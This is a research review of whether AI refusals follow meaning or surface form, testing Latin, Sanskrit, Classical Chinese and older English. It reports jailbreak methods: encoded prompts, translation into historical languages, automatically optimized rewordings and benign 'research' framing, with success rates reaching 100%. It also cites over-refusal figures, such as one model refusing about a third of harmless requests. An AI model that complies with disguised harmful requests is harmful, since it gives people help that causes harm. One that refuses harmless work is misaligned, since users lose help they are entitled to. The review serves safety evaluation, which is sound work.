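# Do AI refusals follow meaning or wording? Evidence from Latin, Sanskrit, Classical Chinese and other historical languages

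## How models learn to refuse, and what a historical language variety is

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Most of the examples used in this training are in modern English, and most of the rest are in a few other living languages. The models can also read Latin, Sanskrit, Classical Chinese and older forms of English, but few of the examples are in these languages.

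Old languages can therefore help show whether a model refuses because of what a request asks for or because of its surface form, meaning the language, script, spelling, grammar and style it is written in. If a model refuses a request in English but carries out the same request in Latin, its refusal depended at least partly on surface form.

### Pretraining and the later training to refuse

Most companies publish little about their training data. Apertus, a family of models from a project led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, is an exception, and its training followed the usual order. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on 15 trillion tokens of text from 1,811 languages. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make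 the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Models learn grammar, facts and how to translate mainly at this stage. The Apertus team filtered toxic material out of the text beforehand, but filtering does not teach a model to decline a request. After pretraining alone, a model may continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on requests paired with good answers, about 3.8 million pairs for Apertus, and in some pairs the request is harmful and the answer is a refusal. The model still learns by predicting text, but now it predicts an assistant's replies.

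Preference alignment comes next, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues name refusal among the behaviours it shapes. For each prompt, the Apertus team collected answers from five other models and ten more from Apertus itself. For most prompts, a separate reward model, trained on people's and AI systems' preferences between answers, scored each answer. The training method then converted each score into a percentile relative to Apertus's own ten answers, so an answer that scored at least as well as nine of them counted as 0.9. Training made answers with high percentiles more probable and the others less probable. On politically or morally contested prompts, a language model instead rated the answers against a published charter, one article of which covers preventing harm and refusing harmful requests.

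The model learns to refuse from examples and scores, and no one at any of these steps writes in a rule such as "if the request is harmful, refuse". It has to generalize to requests it has never seen, and many generalizations fit the same examples. The model could learn to decline requests that would cause harm, or to decline English sentences that resemble the ones it was trained to refuse.

The data for the later stages is much smaller than the pretraining text. For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage and 45 billion in everything after the base model was complete, a ratio of about 130 to 1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts that later data at 2.1 million fine-tuning items and 150,000 preference pairs, most of them about tasks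 such as coding, mathematics and following instructions. Safety data is a smaller part still. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list 13,765 samples from a dedicated safety set among 3,707,851 text samples for fine-tuning, or about one in 270. This figure is only a rough guide to scale, because other sets in the mixture may also contain some refusals and preference alignment adds more.

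Much of the difference arises because refusal examples take more work to produce than pretraining text. Pretraining text already exists, and developers gather it in bulk. For a refusal example, someone has to produce a harmful request, decide what the right answer is and check the result. Xu and colleagues found that the ready-made responses in their safety set declined some harmless prompts and occasionally gave harmful answers to dangerous ones, so they had one model rewrite the responses and another verify them. Adding more refusals does not solve the problem, because it tends to increase over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

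Each additional language adds to the work. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, list the obstacles: native speakers willing to handle such material are expensive and slow to recruit, human testers rarely cover smaller languages at scale, machine translation misses local context, and language models often refuse to translate or generate the harmful prompts. When a language has no native speakers, recruiting them is impossible, though a project could hire scholars instead.

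Safety training therefore covers fewer languages than pretraining. Apertus went from 1,811 languages in pretraining to 149 in all later training, of which safety is a small part. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), XSafety, a widely used set of safety prompts, has 2,800 queries in each of 10 living languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) counts only a few articles that build multilingual safety data for training. The collection by Neuwinger and colleagues is among the broadest, with 60 languages for evaluation and 44 for training. It includes Welsh, Yoruba and Swiss German, but not Latin, Sanskrit or an earlier stage of any language. The safety data for the leading closed models probably has the same gap, but their makers do not publish comparable inventories that would confirm it.

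### Latin, older English and the classical registers

A historical variety is a language, or a stage of a language, that people no longer speak in everyday life. The term covers several quite different situations.

Latin and Sanskrit have no community of native speakers in the ordinary sense, but people still write them. The oldest known Latin inscriptions date from about the seventh century BC. In the ninth century AD, reforms under the Carolingian kings made the distinction between classical Latin and everyday speech sharper, and churchmen, scholars and diplomats kept writing Latin for many centuries more. *LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026), which presents a language model built for Latin, puts the period over which Latin was written at almost four times that of Modern English and more than a hundred times that of most text in a typical web crawl. Describing a prompt only as "Latin" is therefore incomplete,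 because Cicero's Latin differs in vocabulary and often in spelling from a medieval theologian's, and a model may have seen much more of one than the other.

Older English comprises several earlier stages of a living language. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard division: Old English from 450 to 1150, Middle English to 1500, Early Modern English to 1700, and Modern English since then. A present-day reader has to study Old English almost like a foreign language, but can follow Shakespeare, who wrote in Early Modern English, with some footnotes. The boundaries between periods are conventions. When An and colleagues examined the internal activations of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the periods lay along a continuous curve rather than in separate clusters. "Old" and "modern" English are therefore regions on a scale, and a safety test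 result for Early Modern English may not hold for Old English.

Classical Arabic and Classical Chinese are registers that exist, or long existed, alongside a different spoken language. Classical Arabic is the language of the Qur'an. Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and formal speeches, descends directly from it, and Arabic speakers usually call both by the same name. Classical Chinese is the style of the Chinese classics, from around the fifth century BC. Later writers imitated it, using it for almost all formal writing in China until the early twentieth century and for much writing in Japan, Korea and Vietnam. It shares its characters with modern Chinese but differs in grammar and much of its vocabulary.

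The term "dead language" doesn't suit some of these varieties. Latin has its own edition of Wikipedia, and Sanskrit remains in religious and scholarly use. Early Modern English is an earlier form of English. Millions of people recite and study Classical Arabic. Most of the people who wrote Classical Chinese over two thousand years never had it as a mother tongue, so it makes little sense to date its death from the loss of native speakers.

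These distinctions affect what a test can show. Safety training data often includes modern Arabic and modern Chinese, so a request in Classical Arabic or Classical Chinese is fairly close to something the model has trained on. Old English and Sanskrit are further from any safety example, so refusals of requests in those languages are harder to attribute to a shared script or shared words.

### Why old languages make an unusual test

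Models have had little training text of any kind in many small living languages. If a model fails to refuse a harmful request in one of these languages, it may have lacked safety examples, or it may not have understood the request well enough to recognize the harm. Some historical varieties make these causes easier to separate, because centuries of books survive in them and much of that text is online.

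The Latin corpus in McCarthy holds about 24 billion tokens, part of it extracted from FineWeb-2, the web collection that supplied Apertus with its 1,811 languages. That is a lot of text for a language with no native speakers, but a small fraction of a modern pretraining run. Latin is not among the 40 languages with the most documents in FineWeb-2, and all the languages outside those 40 together make up 2.4 percent of the collection. The quality is also uneven, because scanning software garbles old print and web crawls contain a lot of *Lorem ipsum*, the imitation Latin that designers use as filler. McCarthy had to discard well over 70 percent of the samples in one dataset that was supposed to be entirely Latin. How well models read each variety therefore needs to be measured.

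Vocabulary is a further difficulty, because ancient and medieval writers had no words for most of what modern safety examples are about, such as software, bank cards or synthetic drugs. To translate the harmless request "How do I reset the password on my phone?" into Latin, a translator could use the modern coinage *telephonum*, describe the device in a phrase, or keep the English word. For "password" the translator might choose *tessera*, the token that carried the watchword in a Roman camp, but a reader might then think the question was about sentries. Each choice gives the model different clues, and some choices change the meaning slightly. Old words have also acquired new senses. McCarthy's example is the English word "tablet", whose possible meanings have shifted even within the past century.

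### Semantic invariance

What it would mean for refusals to follow meaning can be put in a formula. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that a model refuses request *x*, and let *T*(*x*) be a faithful translation of *x* into another variety. Then semantic invariance requires

*r*(*T*(*x*)) = *r*(*x*).

The formula uses a probability because a model can answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next. Researchers estimate this probability as the share of refusals over repeated attempts or over a set of similar requests. The translation must be faithful because a Latin version that is vaguer than the English one need not receive the same decision.

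The equation has to hold for harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose a model gave these results, with invented figures:

| | Modern English | Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | refuses 98% | refuses 100% |
| Harmless requests | refuses 3% | refuses 100% |

In Latin, the model refuses every request, even a harmless question about the ablative case (bottom row), so its decision depends on the language alone. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests is 95 percentage points in English and zero in Latin. A study that tested only harmful requests (top row) would miss this and report near-perfect invariance.

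Satisfying the equation across all four cells is not enough to show semantic invariance, because a model that refused every request in every language would also satisfy it. The decision must also differ where the meaning differs in a way that matters. Real models show a milder form of this problem. Neuwinger and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on harmful prompts and on harmless twins with nearly the same phrasing. It carried out only 0.2 percent of the harmful prompts in English and 0.4 percent on average in translation, but it also refused 36 percent of the harmless twins in English and 32 percent on average across languages. Qwen3.5-27B, from Alibaba, also carried out 0.4 percent of the translated harmful prompts but refused only 3.5 percent of the twins. The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only 65 percent of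 the "harmless" labels, compared with 91 percent of the "harmful" ones. The gap between the two models is still wide, and testing only harmful prompts would have missed it.

### Attack success rate, judges and the language-only condition

Most studies report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out. A lower rate is safer. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model that misreads a request in Old English may give a confused, useless reply, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. Such replies lower the refusal rate without changing the attack success rate, so a reader who sees only the attack success rate could mistake poor comprehension for safety.

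A judge decides whether each answer counts as harmful help. The judge may be a person but is usually another language model with written criteria. Judges make errors. Neuwinger and colleagues used model judges to check their prompts as well as to score answers, and in an early version one judge would describe a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then return the opposite verdict. They replaced the single verdict with separate yes-or-no questions and combined the answers in code. They also warn that the score for GPT-OSS-20B may be biased, because the judge of its answers came from the same model family. Historical varieties add another problem. A model may answer in the language of the request, so the judge has to read Latin or Sanskrit well enough to recognize harmful help.

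A test of language also has to change only the language. In a language-only condition, researchers translate a request and change nothing else. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), for example, machine-translates 313 harmful English queries into seven other languages for its benchmark. The translated prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues, however, also vary in content, because a model translated each template and then filled in the blanks separately for each language. The choice of filling can matter a great deal. On one of their two test sets, templates that drew unsafe answers with some fillings but not with others accounted for 60 to 100 percent of all unsafe answers, depending on the model.

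This condition is hard to meet with historical varieties. A translator who turns a blunt modern request into polished Ciceronian prose, or into verse, changes the style as well as the language, so if the model then complies, either change could be responsible. Missing vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because a request about modern technology may have no plain equivalent in the old language.

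## Three explanations of why a refusal might fail in an old language

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but carries it out in Latin. Its safety training may have covered English but not Latin, so the model understands the Latin request but has not learned to refuse it (the coverage account). Or the model may refuse by the same internal mechanism in every language, but understand the Latin too poorly to recognize the harm (the meaning account). Or the Latin version may have presented the request differently, for example as a question about history, and the same change would have made the model comply in English too (the framing account).

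Each explanation calls for a different fix. If safety training did not cover Latin, developers need to add training examples in more languages. If the model misread the Latin, refusals should improve as models get better at reading it. If the way the request was presented caused the failure, adding Latin examples will do little, because the same weakness exists in English.

### The coverage account

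Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the idea behind this account in *Jailbroken* and called it mismatched generalization. A request can be unlike anything in the safety training data but still fall within the much wider range of text the model learned to handle in pretraining. The model can then follow the request, but its training to refuse does not extend to it.

Their clearest test used 32 harmful prompts and a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. In plain English, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3 percent of the prompts and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to none. When both the prompt and the answer were encoded, GPT-4 rose to 34 percent and Claude to 38 percent. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3 percent, but it refused only 6 percent of the encoded prompts and gave unclear replies to the other 91 percent, apparently because it could not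 read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since a more capable model can read more forms of text than its safety training covers. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The encoding is only a rough analogy for Latin. When Wei and colleagues encoded the prompt but not the answer, which is closer to changing only the language, GPT-4 answered 9 percent of the prompts and Claude answered none. Latin is a human language that shares much of its vocabulary with Italian, French and English, so training to refuse may extend to it more easily than to strings of letters and digits. Developers were already claiming in 2023 that safety training generalizes across languages. Wei and colleagues saw their result as a reason to be cautious about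 that claim but did not test it directly.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Obscure but Effective*, applied the same reasoning to Classical Chinese, Latin and Sanskrit, which are present in pretraining text but rare in safety data, and called the result "High Capability-Low Alignment". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, give the clearest statement of the mechanism, though they wrote about living languages. In their view, understanding generalizes across languages, but the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones does not. The argument has four steps:

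1. Pretraining teaches a model to understand many languages, including some historical varieties.
2. Safety training uses examples in only a few languages.
3. What the model learns about refusing stays with the languages of those examples.
4. The model can therefore understand a harmful request in Latin and fail to refuse it.

The first two premises are fairly safe for well-documented open models. The disputed premise is whether refusal stays limited to the languages of the training examples. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B further safety training in only English, Chinese and Korean, using six common methods. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, attack success in those three languages ended between 0 and 4 percent. Refusal hardly spread to Swahili, where attack success ended between 44 and 57 percent, compared with 56 percent before the training.

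Results for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, fit the coverage account less well. Attack success in Thai fell from 17 percent to between 0 and 3 percent, although Thai was not among the three training languages. In Bengali it fell from 39 percent to between 9 and 17 percent. The model's original safety training may have included some Thai, which would explain part of the fall. Even so, refusal seems to spread to some languages without new examples and not to others. Supporters of the coverage account therefore need to specify how close a language must be to the safety data to benefit from it. Otherwise, they could attribute a refusal in Latin to the language's closeness to Italian and a failure to its distance from English.

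### The meaning account

The main evidence for this account comes from models' internal activations. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the refusal direction, a direction in those activations that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. They calculated it from English requests alone. When they removed it, refusals also largely disappeared in the other languages where the model had been refusing reliably. They concluded that refusal mechanisms seem to be independent of language.

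If so, it is puzzling that translated requests sometimes succeed. Wang and colleagues place the fault at an earlier step, where the model has to recognize that a request is harmful. The models they examined separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages than in English, so the shared mechanism received a weaker signal. Put as premises, the account is:

1. Requests with the same meaning produce similar internal representations, whatever their language.
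2. One mechanism, shared by all languages, turns recognized harm into a refusal.
3. Refusals should therefore reach any language that the model understands well enough to recognize the harm.
4. Where refusals still appear to fail, the model understood the request poorly or the researchers measured the failure poorly.

Yang and colleagues also found some support for this account. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from a model's middle layers, again using only English, Chinese and Korean. Its accuracy in Swahili was higher for models with better general knowledge scores in Swahili, and levelled off among the strongest. Information about harm therefore seems to become available as a model's understanding of a language improves, although the model may not act on it.

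Poor measurement could also explain an apparent failure. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, rewrote 370 harmful requests in four forms: an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. According to a model judge, the original intent survived in 92 to 94 percent of the first three forms but in only 82 percent of the indirect questions. If a request has lost its harmful purpose, a model that answers it has not necessarily failed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the lack of such checks, along with the weaker safety of older models, inflated the attack success rates in earlier translation studies. The original intent is probably more likely to be lost in Latin or Sanskrit, because a translator has to find substitutes for modern terms.

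The account has three weaknesses. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. Their result shows that refusals share a mechanism in languages where they work, but it cannot show whether they work in Latin. In Yoruba, the one language they tested that did not qualify as safety-aligned, models complied with most harmful requests before any intervention. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that universality was a matter of degree.

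The shared mechanism may also depend on the model. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found that in the late layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, internal features linked to safety overlapped with features that identify the language. In a Gemma model, the two were largely separate. The meaning account could therefore be roughly right for the Gemma model but wrong for the Llama and Qwen models.

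Finally, researchers can blame any failure on poor understanding unless they measure understanding separately. They could ask the model to translate harmless Latin requests on similar subjects, or to answer questions about them. If it does this well but still carries out harmful requests in Latin that it refuses in English, poor understanding is the wrong explanation for that model and language.

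### The framing account

The main argument for the framing account comes from Xu's *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026). Xu tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner on 50 harmful requests in English, Mandarin, Classical Chinese and two living Chinese varieties. Plainly worded or plainly translated requests succeeded 0 to 8 percent of the time in every case. Optimized prompts, which an automated search had reworded until the model complied, succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time, including in Mandarin. Optimized English prompts with no cultural or historical content also reached 100 percent. Xu concluded that the dialect or register was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for high attack success.

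The account then runs as follows:

1. Models refuse a plainly worded harmful request about as often in an old language as in English.
2. Models judge what a person intends partly from how the person presents the request.
3. A presentation that obscures the intent also lowers refusals in modern English.
4. When refusals fail in an old language, the presentation explains most of the failure, and the language is at most one way of changing the presentation.

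Huang and colleagues achieved their high success rates in Latin and Sanskrit with optimized prompts, so those rates are not evidence against this account. The weak point in Xu's evidence is its small sample of 50 requests. Each request changes the rate by two percentage points, so a modest effect of language could go unnoticed. The near-perfect rates for optimized prompts also depend partly on the judge model. Under a second judge, the overall rate fell to 88.8 percent.

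The way a request is presented can also affect a model's response when no old language is involved. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares tasks in benign wording with openly malicious versions. Benign wording made the answers more actionable in every model tested, raising the average score by 0.86 points. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.03 with benign wording and 1.25 with malicious wording. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) tests AI agents, which can use software tools as well as write text, by expressing the same intentions in several forms of Korean request. Unsafe tool use occurred in both model families tested, but the rates for the different forms varied between settings. A presentation that misleads one model may therefore have little effect on another.

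A model may fail to recognize a request's harmful purpose, or it may recognize the purpose and help anyway. Wei and colleagues attributed the second failure to competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts requests presented as "for research" or "for educational purposes" in this category. Better recognition of harm would help only with the first failure.

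Under the framing account, it is also unclear what counts as the same request. A question about how something happened in the past can differ in meaning from a request for instructions, so semantic invariance does not require the same decision on both. A reasonable test is whether full answers to both would give the person the same practical help. If they would, only the presentation differs, and the model should refuse both.

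### What the accounts predict

The three explanations predict different results on five tests. The table assumes that the model reads Latin well and that the translation is faithful. "Internal signals" are patterns in a model's activations that researchers can use to tell whether it has registered a request as harmful and whether it is about to refuse.

| Test | Coverage account | Meaning account | Framing account |
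|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation into Latin | Refusals fall and harmful help rises | Refusals stay close to the English rate | Refusals stay close to the English rate |
| Reworded requests in modern English | Little change, if the wording is ordinary | Little change, if the meaning is the same | Refusals fall when the new wording obscures the intent |
| Internal signals of harm | The model registers the subject, but the refusal signal is weak in Latin | Harm and refusal signals are about as strong in Latin as in English | Signals are strong for plain requests in both languages and change with the presentation |
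| Safety training in modern languages only | Little improvement in Latin | Latin improves along with the modern languages | Plain requests improve in Latin, but disguised ones still succeed in every language |
| Harmless requests in Latin | The model answers, perhaps with fewer mistaken refusals than in English | The model refuses about as rarely as in English | The model refuses more often only when the presentation looks suspicious |

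None of the three explanations predicts that a model will refuse harmless Latin requests simply because they are in Latin. If a model does this, its training may have taught it to treat unusual language as a warning sign. That could happen if nearly all the Latin examples that developers added to the safety data were harmful.

Zhou and colleagues' tests of five models provide some evidence on rewording. On average, the form of a request made little difference. Of 20 comparisons between a new form and the original wording, only six showed a statistically significant change in harmful help, and in five of those the new form reduced it. But between 5 and 13 percent of the requests that a model handled safely in the original wording drew harmful help in at least one other form. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers ran the original wording five times on two of the models,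 no request that had been handled safely drew harmful help. Changes in intent also explain little of the effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.8 percent of requests drew harmful help in at least one form, and 25.9 percent did so after the researchers excluded forms that had lost the original intent.

Models' decisions on harmless requests also changed with the form of the request. Out of 250 harmless requests, models refused between 6 and 18 percent in some new form after answering them in the original wording. A model can therefore have the same average refusal rate in two forms and still make different decisions on many individual requests. In their simple versions, neither the coverage account nor the meaning account predicts this, at least for the forms that stay in English. The framing account fits somewhat better, although most of these rewordings were ordinary, undisguised paraphrases or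 translations.

In the Chinese translations, a lower refusal rate did not always mean more harmful help. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4 percent of the harmful requests in English and 58.6 percent in Chinese, but its rate of harmful help also fell, from 14.9 to 7.8 percent, because more of its Chinese answers were neither refusals nor useful help. The drop in refusals alone could look like a failure of coverage.

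The results of safety training only in modern languages differ by model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after training in high-resource languages alone, attacks from the multilingual test set AdvBench-x succeeded 1.16 percent of the time against Gemma-2-9B and 5.88 percent against Qwen3-8B. On MultiJail, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 23.39 percent. Gemma's low rate is consistent with Upadhyaya and Sikdar's finding that its safety features are largely separate from language, but the comparison is loose because they studied an earlier Qwen model.

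### Where the accounts can be combined

The meaning and framing accounts are compatible. A model may refuse plain requests based on their meaning in every language it reads well, and still misjudge a request in any language when the presentation hides its purpose. Both accounts conflict with the coverage account over plain translations. If a model reads Latin well but carries out many more harmful requests in faithful, plainly worded Latin translations than in English, coverage is the best explanation of the three.

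The coverage and framing accounts can also be true together, if Latin matters mainly when the presentation is already misleading. To find out, researchers would need attack success rates for plain and disguised requests in both languages. With *L* for Latin, *E* for English, and *a* for the attack success rate, the extra effect of combining them is

[*a*(*L*, disguised) − *a*(*E*, disguised)] − [*a*(*L*, plain) − *a*(*E*, plain)].

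Suppose plain requests succeed 2 percent of the time in English and 4 percent in Latin, while disguised requests succeed 40 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Latin. Latin then adds 2 points to the success rate of plain requests and 30 points to that of disguised ones. A study that only translated plain requests would miss most of this effect. Xu's optimized prompts cannot show whether an old language helps disguised requests more than plain ones, because they succeeded almost every time in every language, which left no room for a further increase.

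A broader version of the coverage account partly includes the framing account. Wei and colleagues apply mismatched generalization to any form of request that pretraining covers and safety training does not, including unusual formats and styles as well as languages. On this view, a disguised English request succeeds because the safety data had too few examples of that disguise. Xu attributes the failures to how models handle requests in an unfamiliar form, and rejects missing dialect data as the cause. This fits the broader version but contradicts the narrower one about languages. The broader version does not explain cases where the model recognizes the harm and helps anyway, since those involve competing objectives.

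The coverage and meaning accounts are harder to reconcile, but both could be partly right. A model could detect harm in middle layers that all languages share, then produce refusals in later layers that depend more on the language. Yang and colleagues hold roughly this view, which would explain why information about harm can be present in a model that still complies.

The two accounts also differ on what happens as models improve. If the problem is coverage, a model that reads Latin better will give usable answers to more harmful requests without refusing more reliably, much as GPT-4 answered encoded prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. If the problem is poor understanding, a model that reads better should also refuse more reliably. Each account could be right at a different level of ability. A model that barely reads Old English gives useless answers, a somewhat better one may follow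 a request without recognizing the harm, and a strong one may recognize it and refuse. Attack success would then rise and later fall as models improve. To check this, researchers would have to test models of several sizes from one family and measure how well each reads the language.

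## Refusal rates measured in Classical Chinese, Latin and Sanskrit

If the coverage account is right, translating a harmful request into an old language and changing nothing else should make a model more likely to comply. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. At the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, Huang and colleagues reported very high attack success rates in Classical Chinese, Latin and Sanskrit. Xu later repeated the Classical Chinese test with better controls and found that plain translations rarely succeeded.

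### Optimized prompts in three classical languages

The main test by Huang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English collection. They also tried optimized prompts in three classical languages on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with these attack success rates:

| Target model | Latin | Sanskrit | Classical Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 100% |
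| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 100% |

With 50 requests per language, the lowest rate, 94 percent, means that only three requests failed. In Classical Chinese, the rate was also at least 98 percent on two other collections, one of 100 requests and one of 60.

The Latin and Sanskrit rates cannot confirm the lack of safety training that Huang and colleagues inferred from them, because there was no test of the same requests in either language without the optimization. A rate of 100 percent in Latin could come from the language, the optimization or the two together.

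There is slightly more evidence for Classical Chinese. On Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Classical Chinese alone succeeded with 9 of 50 requests (18 percent). A partial version of the optimization raised the rate to 60 percent and the full version to 100 percent, so most of the effect on this model came from the optimization.

The 18 percent rate is still the strongest sign in either study that Classical Chinese by itself weakens refusals. Interpreting it would require the rate for plain English requests on the same model. That rate was probably low, since three of the six earlier attack methods that Huang and colleagues ran for comparison succeeded at most 2 percent of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Something besides the language may also have changed, because they describe the condition as a classical Chinese "context", which may include more than a translation.

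### Plain translation into Classical Chinese

Xu tried to separate the effect of the language from the effect of optimizing the prompts. The experiment covered Classical Chinese and two living varieties, Shanghainese and Cantonese. Xu tested each variety under six conditions. Three used plain requests: the English original, a Mandarin translation and a translation into the variety itself. The other three used optimized prompts, two in the variety and one in Mandarin. Testing every condition on two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, gave 36 combinations. Xu ran the same 50 AdvBench requests for each combination, 1,800 tests in all, through the companies' online services in May 2026.

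Xu tested optimized English prompts separately from the 36 cells, in a control that also covered Mandarin and another Chinese register. The table gives the results for Classical Chinese and the English control.

| Condition | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 2% | 2% |
| Plain Mandarin | 2% | 2% |
| Plain Classical Chinese | 2% | 8% |
| Optimized Mandarin | 100% | 100% |
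| Optimized Classical Chinese (both versions) | 100% | 100% |
| Optimized English (separate control) | 100% | 100% |

Plain translation into Classical Chinese did not change the success rate on GPT-4o, but on DeepSeek-Reasoner the rate rose from 2 to 8 percent. Across all 36 cells, 22 of the 900 plain requests succeeded, compared with 899 of the 900 optimized ones. The one optimized prompt that failed was in Mandarin.

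A model could also fail to carry out a plain Classical Chinese request because it did not understand it. This probably explains few of the failures, since both models gave usable answers to nearly every optimized prompt in Classical Chinese. But an optimized prompt may be easier to follow than a terse translation, so misunderstanding could explain some of them. A language model produced the translations, and errors in them would also tend to lower the success rate.

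These results count against the strong form of the coverage account, which holds that a change of language is enough to get past most refusals. They agree with *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which reports that plain translation into living languages was no longer enough to get past current models' refusals. But refusals carry over to Classical Chinese fairly easily because it is close to modern Chinese, which DeepSeek's safety training very probably covers well. A model that refuses plain requests in Classical Chinese might still comply with them in Sanskrit.

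### What 4 in 50 against 1 in 50 can show

The increase on DeepSeek-Reasoner is the only Classical Chinese result in Xu's experiment that favours the coverage account. Of the 50 requests, 4 succeeded in plain Classical Chinese and 1 in plain English, a difference of only three requests.

Because the same 50 requests appear in both languages, only those with different outcomes bear on the comparison. Suppose that the request that succeeded in English failed in Classical Chinese. Then five requests had different outcomes, four succeeding only in Classical Chinese and one only in English. If language made no difference, each of these five would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, is

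2 × (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 12/32 = 37.5%.

Suppose instead that the request that succeeded in English also succeeded in Classical Chinese. Then only three requests had different outcomes, all in the same direction. The probability of that happening by chance is 2/2³, or 25 percent. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5 percent before they treat a difference as real, so chance could easily have produced this one.

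Xu's design also directly shows how noisy the results can be. Each model was run three times in plain English and three times in plain Mandarin, once for each variety studied, although neither condition depends on the variety. In the three plain Mandarin runs, 1, 3 and 1 requests succeeded on GPT-4o. The number of successes can therefore change by two with no change of language. DeepSeek-Reasoner was steadier, with one success in each of its six English and Mandarin runs, so its four successes in Classical Chinese stand out a little more.

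However, 8 percent was the highest rate among the experiment's six cells with plain translations into a variety, and the other five ranged from 0 to 4 percent. The highest of six noisy figures will often look like an effect even when there is none.

Plain Classical Chinese succeeded on 4 of 50 requests with DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1 of 50 with GPT-4o. The 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true rates that fit these results reasonably well, are about 3 to 19 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 0.4 to 10.5 percent for GPT-4o. If the 50 requests are typical of harmful requests in general, plain Classical Chinese probably succeeds no more than about a fifth of the time on DeepSeek-Reasoner and a tenth of the time on GPT-4o, well below the rates for optimized prompts.

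The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. A true refusal rate of 8 percent in Classical Chinese and 2 percent in English would fit the DeepSeek-Reasoner data well, and a difference of that size would matter in a model with millions of users. A study would need about 200 requests in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. GPT-4o's measured rates were equal, but its true rates could still differ by several percentage points in either direction.

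Combining the plain requests from all the cells gives larger numbers:

| Plain requests, both models | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 of 300 | 1.7% |
| Mandarin | 8 of 300 | 2.7% |
| Classical Chinese, Shanghainese and Cantonese | 9 of 300 | 3.0% |

The coverage account predicts this order, with English lowest and the less common varieties highest. But the highest and lowest rows differ by only four requests, and the 300 tests in each row are repeats of the same 50 requests, so they carry less information than 300 different requests would.

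### Why a rate of 100 percent hides differences

The optimized prompts have the opposite problem, because their success rates were too close to 100 percent to show differences between languages.

Part of the reason is that these tests allow repeated attempts. Xu allowed up to 25 for each request and counted a success if any attempt worked. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

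1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time in English and 60 percent of the time in Latin. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 83 percent in English and 99 percent in Latin. With 25 attempts, both are above 99.9 percent, and a study of 50 requests would almost certainly report 100 percent for each language. The final rates would not show that Latin was twice as effective per attempt. Real attempts are not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones, but the effect is similar.

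Xu acknowledges this limit and calls the lack of difference between the optimized conditions "a null constrained by ceiling saturation".

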